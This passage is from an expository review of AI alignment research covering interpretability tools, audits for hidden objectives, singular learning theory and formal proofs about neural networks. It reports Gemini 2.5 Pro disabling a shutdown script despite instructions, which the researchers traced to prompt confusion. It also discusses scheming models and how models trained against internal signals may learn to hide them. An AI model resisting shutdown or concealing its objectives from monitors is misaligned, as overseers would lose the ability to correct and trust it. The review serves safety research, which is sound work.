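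Lindsey's team also worked on the audit of the later Claude Opus 4.5. Neither these audits nor Google DeepMind's production probes required anything close to a full explanation of a model.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (Nanda and colleagues) drew a general lesson from cases like Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025 they announced that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their goal and would work directly on safety problems, using whatever method was simplest. They wanted their research to be useful within about ten years, and they thought artificial general intelligence was likely enough to arrive in two to five years that they favoured work that would be ready by then.

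Their disappointment came mostly from sparse autoencoders, on which they had spent much of 2024. They had improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, the standard measure, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would handle a distribution shift better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results on making models forget chosen knowledge were similarly poor. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, autoencoders did not beat a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

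The team still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. But it recommends measuring progress by *proxy tasks*, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal, such as finding a planted objective.

Gao thinks giving up on full understanding would be a mistake. He compares working without it to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. It would matter most where several explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as with scheming. He also argues that developers who know why an alignment method works can better predict when it will stop working,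 and that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point.

One commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense. The world is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it. Gao might settle for a person being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of one answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it, and so would still have to deal with all the detail. If the aim is only to be more reliable than existing tools, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious.

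This objection applies to perfect understanding, which Gao doesn't need. He concedes that full understanding might be impossible and presents the work as a large bet with a large payoff. A reply in the same thread gives a better reason to continue the work. Using an internal signal to select or train models favours models in which that signal is hidden, just as penalising written reasoning favours models that hide their reasoning. An account of the mechanism itself might be harder to evade, and would also explain why a signal had stopped working. The reply suggests judging ambitious research by what it might achieve with ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

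*The pragmatic interpretability trap* also criticises the pragmatic view, and argues that task scores push out understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and on any single task it has to compete with methods that treat the model as a black box. The research that survives is whatever scored best, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

The two camps disagree less about what to do than these arguments suggest. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to continue with ambitious work, and Gao's commenter likes most of its research directions. They disagree mainly about how much time remains and whether better scores on Gao's tests would eventually lead to something useful. Sparse autoencoders give reason to doubt the second point, since their scores improved for a year before anyone could say what the improvement was good for.

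### How much the explanations leave out

An explanation of a network is incomplete if replacing part of the network with the explanation makes the network perform worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq quantified this loss for sparse autoencoders. When researchers replaced a language model's activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires replacing activations at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

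Bushnaq added that the usual way of reporting results hides the damage. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes far more training because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. Gao broadly agreed but also wanted to judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, thought that the conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately and that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. In late 2025, his team still saw no sign that the errors were going away.

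Autoencoders may have been solving a problem that networks do not have. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and earlier helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which he blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools. He reports that 99-100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network includes later design improvements but keeps the same size and training data. He extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

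His colleagues followed in November with a study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them and predict when they fire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, a result that testingthewaters (2026) highlights in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

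Others doubt that this changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's "most neurons" do not necessarily conflict, because someone could know when each neuron fires and still understand little of what billions of them compute together. The 2.9% is also not as small as it looks, since Bushnaq's warning about late improvements applies to it too.

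The average also barely reflects rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful on one input in a billion, an explanation could leave out the responsible mechanism and its average loss would barely change. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right for almost all the inputs someone had checked. Discussing the Goodfire work, testingthewaters makes the related point that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters a great deal which inputs the explanations cover.

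### Plausible stories and simpler methods

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The software reported brain activity that predicted social emotions, because the analysis had made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

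Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. Some researchers already do part of this. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions in the network's activations. Gao favours a test in which researchers write down when a feature should be active, generate activations from that description alone, and check whether the model still performs well when these replace the real ones. A vague explanation would fail this test. Both accounts of the cat-and-car neuron sound reasonable, but either the field was mistaken about its most famous example for years or Cammarata is mistaken now.

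A more direct check is to plant the answer in advance. Stephen Casper, a critic of how the field measures progress, helped develop a benchmark for testing whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in networks. Filan (2023) interviewed him about the benchmark and what people should want from such tools. Anthropic's auditing game applied the same idea to a language model's objectives.

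Even a correct explanation may be unnecessary if an easier method gives the same answer. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or shutting down took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model complied every time, so they stopped investigating.

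Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and say that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. Potts, though unconvinced by Cammarata, disputes such verdicts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He lists advances that came out of interpretability, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language and vision models. These successes made models more capable, but they do not show that anyone can find a dangerous motive. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, is better evidence against their claim. It also supports the case for simple tools, since a single steering vector was enough.

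### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and has a search method that finds such objectives with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls to 0.1(1 − s)/(1 − 0.1s). With s = 0.75, the share of teams that succeeded in the auditing game, the chance falls to about 2.7%. With s = 0.1, it falls only to about 9.1%.

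Researchers can measure s for objectives they planted themselves. An objective that arose on its own might be harder to find, because nobody chose it and no training document describes it. s could also fall if developers trained models against the signals the search relies on.

Failing to find an objective in a near-complete explanation of a model would in principle be much more convincing evidence that it is absent, since any objective that affected the model's outputs would have to appear somewhere in the explanation. Partial tools cannot provide such strong evidence because the objective may lie in the part they leave out, which Hilton estimates is more than 99.99% of a leading model.

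## Mathematical theories of training and generalisation

Researchers can try to explain the training process and which objectives it was likely to produce, instead of searching the finished model for a hidden objective. Many different computations would have scored equally well in training, and the network learned one of them.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this case for alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. Several of them work at Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how networks develop. They point out that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model trains on, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or on people's preferences between answers. The data affect which structures form inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Developers choose the data and observe the behaviour, but they know little about how one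 leads to the other.

Someone who knew the toy network's training data, starting weights and gradient descent rule could have predicted before training that the network would fail on reversed pairs. Researchers cannot yet make such predictions for a language model.

### How tightly the data constrain the weights

Timaeus uses *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Its central quantity, the *local learning coefficient* (λ), measures the complexity of a trained solution by how little room the weights have to vary before the loss rises.

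Let w\* be a local minimum of the loss, meaning that no small change to the weights improves on it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the *multiplicity*, is a second geometric number that equals 1 in the examples below. Halving ε then multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ). So λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half as much excess loss, as Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain.

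With a single weight w and an excess loss of w², the settings with excess loss at most ε run from −√ε to √ε. Their total length is 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and a weight that never affects the loss contributes 0. For a model with d weights whose excess loss grows quadratically in every direction, λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a much smaller λ because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect. In the toy network, the loss on the training pairs depends on the output weight v but not on the output weight u, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1. Adding reversed pairs to the data would make the loss depend on u too, and raise λ to 1.

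### When a simpler but less accurate solution wins

Most results in singular learning theory are about *Bayesian inference*, which gives every setting of the weights a prior probability and then updates it on the data. After n training examples, the probability of a region W around w\* is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's *free energy*. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give Watanabe's formula for large n:

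F_n(W) = n·ℓ_n(w\*) + λ(w\*)·log n − (m(w\*) − 1)·log log n + O_p(1)

Here ℓ_n(w\*) is the average loss on the n examples, λ and m are as defined above, and log is the natural logarithm. O_p(1) stands for the remaining terms, which stay bounded as n grows and include the effect of the region's prior probability. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows only with log n, so accuracy matters more as the data accumulate.

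Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 30. Both have m = 1, and we assume the leftover terms are equal.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 179 | 307 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,276 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 2,277 | 2,277 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,345 | Complex |

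The simple solution is more probable as long as n/log n is below the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss, here 20/0.01 = 2,000. The change is abrupt, with the simple solution over 1,100 times as probable as the complex one at 19,000 examples and the complex one about 57,000 times as probable at 21,000. If the two losses were equal, the simple solution would remain more probable however large n became.

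Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment. They take the complex solution to be the behaviour the developers want, with all its exceptions and edge cases, and the simple solution to be a shortcut that mostly matches it. With too little data, a model could settle on the shortcut even if only the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss.

But developers train networks by gradient descent, and its link to Bayesian inference is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment, in which small transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The theory predicts this order. However, the experiment does not show how many training steps correspond to a given n, so developers cannot yet use the formula to predict when such a switch will happen.

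### Following λ through training

Researchers have to estimate λ for a real network. The standard method takes noisy gradient steps near w\* and measures how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is nβ times that rise, where β controls how strongly the steps favour weights with low loss.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a language model with about 3 million weights. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into five stages, most of which matched visible changes in the model. The model first learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow which, and then learned common longer sequences. Over the next two stages it formed an *induction circuit*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

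*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended the estimates to models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, as the theory predicts. This is a useful check because no one knows the true λ of a large transformer.

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a stricter test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model predicts closing brackets. They first used ablation and similar interventions to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around every component at all 154 checkpoints, to check whether the results agreed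 with those of the interventions. The standard estimator moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so they restricted the moves to a region where the predictions held.

At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components similarly to ablation (rank correlation 0.64). During training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since comparing each component's curvature with the *typical* component's ablation effect gave 0.50.

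A different measure, which counts the directions the data constrain and is conceptually closer to λ, was more specific to each component. Yet within the circuit, its correlation with the growth of the components' effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the end-of-training correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

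These results suggest that λ tracks the model's overall development more than it signals the appearance of a particular mechanism. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Timaeus, had already conceded part of this in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. He expects clear transitions in small systems, but said that nobody expects hundreds of clear steps in the overall curves of large models, so researchers would need ways to look more closely.

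Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because the model's own actions affect the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies a toy case in which an agent learns the shortest path across a grid. The agent's behaviour moved rapidly from one plateau to another, and the estimate of λ rose sharply at those transitions. Most worries about reward-seeking concern reinforcement learning, but this grid task is much simpler than the work of a coding agent.

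### Choosing data to choose the algorithm

If researchers know how data affect a model's internal structure, they can try to choose data that produce the structure they want. Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. They measure *susceptibilities*, which record how much an internal quantity, such as the λ of one solution, would change if a training example counted for slightly more. If χ is the matrix of these numbers, then dμ = χ dh, where dh is a small change in the weighting of the data and dμ is the resulting change in the internal quantities. To get a desired dμ, they compute dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This is the smallest change in weighting that has the desired effect, or comes as close as possible.

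They first tried this on the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter model. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and retrained the model with those tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. When the tokens counted for nothing, the circuit almost never formed. When they counted two or four times as much, it formed earlier, and at four times the models often had three of the attention heads that do the copying, instead of the usual one or two.

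Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, but left out of the training data strings such as "))((", which have as many opening as closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that only counts wrongly accepts them.

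| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings, 100 models |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both rules give the same answer on all of the extra strings, so Wang and Murfet changed how the models generalised without training them on any example where the rules disagree. This was not possible for the toy network, where no pair in the usual order could have moved u.

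One of their predictions failed. They had chosen the "almost equal" strings to raise the λ of the counting solution, but λ fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. The models still shifted in the intended direction, but for a different reason. The prediction may have failed because the changes to the data were too large for a method based on small ones.

The method also required examples of the alternatives it was used to choose between. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 30 models whose accuracy on the omitted strings they already knew. A developer worried about scheming has no such collection of honest and scheming models, and would first have to make one or find another way to describe the difference between them.

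### A mechanics of learning

Singular learning theory is one attempt at a mathematical account of how networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such an account is already emerging. They call it *learning mechanics*, by analogy with physics, and base their case on five bodies of work.

| Body of work | Example |
| --- | --- |
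| Cases that researchers can solve exactly | Networks without ReLU-like steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first |
| Simplifying limits | With infinitely wide layers, features either stay frozen or adapt during training, depending on how the outputs are scaled |
| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls predictably with more computing power, data and weights |
| Theories of hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) | Developers can tune the step size on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one |
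| Behaviour shared across systems | Image generators with different designs turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures |

Most quantities these theories predict are aggregates. The best known is the loss, which follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies it by about the same factor. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, the factor is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Researchers measure these exponents but cannot yet derive them for realistic networks.

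Another is *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. When researchers train a typical network by gradient descent on the full dataset with step size η, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. Above 2/η, steps along the steepest direction become unstable, as the toy network illustrates. Its loss on the input (3, 5) was 4(v − 1)², which has a curvature of 8, so each step multiplies the error in v by 1 − 8η. With η = 0.1, 2/η is 20, well above 8, and the error shrinks quickly because the factor is 0.2. With η = 0.3, 2/η is about 6.7, below 8, and the factor is −1.4, so every step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network the loss is not a perfect parabola, and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions until the steps are stable again.

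Experiments can clearly confirm or refute predictions like these, and the results on step size already save developers money, but none of the predictions is about what a model will try to do.

### What averages leave out

A complete theory of training would solve some alignment problems outright, because developers could rule out certain outcomes using only the training data and the optimisation procedure. Resolution, a non-profit that the founders of Timaeus set up with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument but aims only for a better theory than exists now. It has a $160 million grant, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Its founders also say singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

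The main objection is that a law about averages can be accurate and still miss the behaviour that matters. A scaling law forecasts how well a model predicts text, and it would be equally accurate for a schemer and an honest model with the same loss. Many of the laws also describe the typical result of training from random starting weights, not the particular network a developer is about to release.

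The free-energy formula applies to rare behaviour if that behaviour lowers the training loss. Suppose a pattern appears in one training example in a billion, and learning it lowers the loss on that example by 1 but raises λ by 1. A solution that includes the pattern then becomes more probable than one that omits it once n/log n exceeds a billion, which takes about 24 billion examples.

Behaviour that appears only outside training is harder to analyse. The correct and faulty toy networks have the same λ and the same loss on the training data, so the formula's main terms are equal for both. The two parenthesis rules also had equal losses, but they responded differently to changes in the data, and Wang and Murfet could use that difference. Whether honest and scheming models differ in a similar way is an open question.

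Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study networks at several levels, much as they study people through physics, biology and psychology, and that all the levels are probably necessary. They accept that learning mechanics is the level furthest from a model's goals and personality, and expect mechanistic interpretability to connect the two. A theory of training could help by defining "feature" and "circuit" precisely and showing when common assumptions about them hold. This division of labour is reasonable, but the alignment benefits then depend on the connection between levels. Ji and colleagues tested one such connection, which was weak where it needed to be specific.

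Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI with early steam engines. Engineers built those engines by trial and error, but fatal accidents increased as pressures and temperatures rose, and making the engines safe required thermodynamics. They admit that the degree of understanding needed for AI safety may be out of reach. The comparison favours their case because a boiler bursts when its overall pressure gets too high, and a theory of averages can predict pressure. There may be no similar overall measure for a hidden motive in one model.

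The analogy fits better with Christiano's worry that very capable models might pursue reward regardless of the details of training. A tendency that general would appear across many models and datasets, so a theory of typical outcomes might predict it before anyone had trained a dangerous model.

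## Proofs about what a network will do

A theory of typical outcomes leaves open what a particular network will do. A proof about that network's weights could settle the question, so some researchers regard such a proof as the best explanation a developer could have. *Formal verification*, proving that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do, already works for some ordinary software. Jason Gross, who led the main study of such proofs for networks, earlier worked on verifying the encryption code behind the web's HTTPS protocol (interview in Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*).

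### What a formal guarantee contains

Suppose the inputs to the correct toy network are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 4,096 pairs would show that every output equals the gap. The record of those runs is a valid proof, but it gives no insight because it treats each pair as a separate fact. A shorter proof considers two cases, depending on which number is larger. In each case, one neuron outputs the gap and the other outputs 0. This proof covers every pair of real numbers, and it is short because it uses how the network works.

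Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this observation into a way of measuring understanding. Their guarantees have the form

E[f(l, M(x))] ≥ b

where x is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is its correct answer, f scores the network's output and b is the bound. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a lower bound on accuracy.

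The proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and computes a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. An explanation of the network can guide the program, but the program cannot rely on the explanation being true, because a false explanation could then produce a false bound.

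A program that always outputs 0% gives a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy and takes almost no computation. One that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running half the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves a lower bound of at most 50%. A good explanation should give a tighter bound for the same number of steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an explanation of a network good, notes that researchers can use the method to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, however they found it.

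### Finding the largest number in a list

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no ReLU layers. The about 16.8 million possible lists are few enough to check them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The models all work in much the same way. The attention head gives much more attention to larger numbers in the list, and copies a mixture of the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention each one gets. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and about 140 times as much as a number four smaller. In the list (20, 16, 11, 16), the 20 gets about 98.6% of the attention.

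The researchers built 102 proof strategies that used more or less of this account. The first big reduction in computation is possible because the head outputs a mixture. If a model is right on every simpler list made from the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number from the original, it must be right on the original list. The last number matters separately because the model gives its answer at that position. The program therefore has to consider about 64³, or 262,000, combinations of three numbers, times a small factor. Gross told Filan that this step requires knowing only that the model finds its answer by attending to a single number. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would mean checking about 10³⁶ lists, while the computation for this proof would grow only about 25-fold.

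Strategies that need less computation consider two numbers at a time, so they must take the worst case separately for different parts of the model. Some also replace the full table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next.

| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
| --- | --- |
| Check every list | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% |
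| Check combinations of two numbers | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 67.5% |
| Use the cheapest approximations for the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 28.3% |

Moving from three numbers to two cut the work from about 34 million operations to about 2 million. The last two strategies save little or no work at this size and would help only in larger models.

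A bound of 95.3% means that the proof could not establish whether the model is right on the other 4.7% of lists, about 790,000 of them, not that the model fails on them. Sampling gives a far better estimate of average accuracy. Testing 10,000 random lists would put it at 99.92%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. But the proof identifies particular lists on which the model cannot fail, including lists nobody has tested, which random sampling cannot do. Gross told Filan that the same strategies can be used to give dangerous cases more weight, or to try to show that no failure exists, though the bounds might then be much worse. Ruling out a failure on one input in a billion would take a far tighter proof than any of the shortcuts achieved here.

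The method did better as a measure of understanding. Shorter proofs left fewer of the model's quantities unexplained. Among proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter when the explanation was more accurate, that is, when the model's attention scores were closer to a single pattern. Gross and colleagues call some of this evidence suggestive, and acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the models.

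### Why small errors add up

Ablation usually sets the unexplained parts of a network to average values, but a proof has to assume the worst possible values. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred small contributions to an output, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. Unless the proof can show that they cancel, it has to allow for a total as large as 1.

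The effect is much worse when errors pass through several steps. In the largest-number models, the attention scores come from multiplying four grids of weights. In one model, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each grid and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores. For comparison, raising a number by one changes its score by about 7.

| How the proof bounds the remainder's effect | Bound |
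| --- | --- |
| Multiply out all four grids | 1.85 |
| Use the best shortcut that multiplies out only some of them | 5.67 |
| Combine the most that each grid can stretch its input | 43 |
| Do work proportional only to the number of weights | 97 |
| Combine the overall size of each grid | 2,732 |

The remainder's true effect is equivalent to a difference of about a quarter of a step between numbers. The proofs that need the least computation must allow for an effect of 14 steps, or even several times the whole range from 0 to 63, because they cannot rule out that the four remainders line up in the most damaging way.

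Filling the grids with random values of similar size gave an effect of about 1.31. The true effect was about four standard deviations higher, so the remainder had some pattern. But treating it as random would have underestimated the effect by less than a third, while the cautious bounds overestimated it by factors of 3 to nearly 1,500.

ARC, which funded the work, concluded in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that no harmful pattern exists is often much harder than searching for one and finding none. For example, mathematicians have not proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although this seems to be true. ARC therefore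 accepts a revisable estimate instead of certainty.

Gross was more optimistic, telling Filan in an interview that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. But he also wanted to alter the networks, for example by training them further to suppress the noise. ARC's objection is strongest against proofs about unaltered networks.

### Other tasks and larger models

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to judge between rival explanations. They trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how such networks work, but neither was enough on its own to prove a useful bound.

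Their own proof starts from an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the others in that network, then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is too large for any such difference to overturn, the real network must be right. This proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the models, three times faster than brute force. The explanation therefore captures much of what many of these models do, but the speedup is small, and the bound was weaker for most of the models. According to Gross, nearly all the work in such proofs goes into bounding the difference between the ideal and the real network.

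Writing each proof by hand would not be practical for language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to construct one from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that represents all of a model's layers with a single set of features. The proof replaces the model's activations with the crosscoder's version and bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

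where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the method gave no useful bound for the whole model, though it did within a single layer of neurons.

The attempt still identified part of what remains unexplained. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, which should make later proofs easier.

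A less ambitious option is to prove something only about inputs close to one researchers have already studied. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the mechanisms inside transformers. Even so, it reports a tightness gap of 30.2 percentage points at layer 1 of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its longest chain of guarantees covers four layers of a synthetic transformer.

### From networks to the world

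A proof about a network's outputs would not by itself show that those outputs are safe to act on. To address this, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, calls for a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

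Critics object that such a proof applies only to the world model, which may differ from the real world. Suppose the verifier establishes the one-in-a-million figure, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. The chance of harm is then only guaranteed to be below about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% estimate, which the verifier did not check.

Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact. It can let uncertain quantities vary over wide ranges, so that the proof covers every world within them, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup system when observations fall outside those ranges. Testing also depends on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a model at least lets others criticise them. This reply is good for a machine whose surroundings engineers can measure, but much weaker for a general assistant that could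 do harm by persuading people. Nobody knows how to set suitable ranges for human reactions, and ranges wide enough to be safe might be too wide to prove anything useful.

Some specifications can be written while describing very little of the world. Gross's example is a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". This guarantee is stronger than it sounds. An attacker who could run any program through the browser could make it print, so the proof rules out that kind of attack too. Gross would rather have an AI write a small program and prove things about that program than prove things about the AI. Filan objected that aircraft still need pilots and air traffic controllers, apparently because no simple program does their jobs as well, so important systems may need a complicated component. Gross accepted that this was possible. In that case he would first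 simplify the network, or have an AI rebuild it on the same principles in a form that is easier to verify.

### When AI writes the proofs

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Verifying a program this way has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, the roughly 30 million lines of the Linux operating system would need at least 300 million lines of proof. Gross thought in early 2025 that leading AI models could already do most of the reasoning, and that the rest was largely engineering. By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of mathematical results that had gone unproved for decades.

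This makes Gross's preferred route, proving things about the programs that AI writes, much more realistic. It also reduces the need to trust the AI. A proof written by a scheming model would still be valid if it passed a sound checker, though people would have to make sure that it proves the statement they care about. Explanations of networks also require less trust when they take the form of proofs, because anyone can measure the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. It is hard to tell how good the labels are when a language model labels another model's neurons.

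Better provers help less with guarantees about large networks, because the length of a compact proof depends on the steps needed to check it, not the effort of finding it. An AI could try millions of strategies where Gross and colleagues tried 102, and might find short proofs that people would have missed. But it cannot find a short, tight proof if none exists, and a failed search would not show whether one does. A famous theorem can have a proof that is hard to find but easy to check, whereas every proof of a statement about a trillion trained weights might be nearly as long as running the model on every input. It is an open question whether surprising behaviour must always have a short explanation.

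Gross told Filan that he did not expect proofs about deployed models as they are, except proofs that run the model and merge a few nearly identical cases. He said this before the advances of 2026, but his reason was that a proof can only be so compact before its bound becomes useless, and better provers do not change that limit for a fixed network. Developers could change the network instead, and Gross thinks they might manage this where the stakes are high enough to justify the effort.

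## Heuristic mathematical explanations

A proof about a network has to rule out every damaging way its parts could interact. Mathematicians often cannot rule out such interactions between the quantities they study, but they still make good estimates. They treat the quantities as unrelated until someone finds a relation, and then correct the estimate. ARC wants to explain neural networks with arguments of this kind.

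### Counting twin primes without a proof

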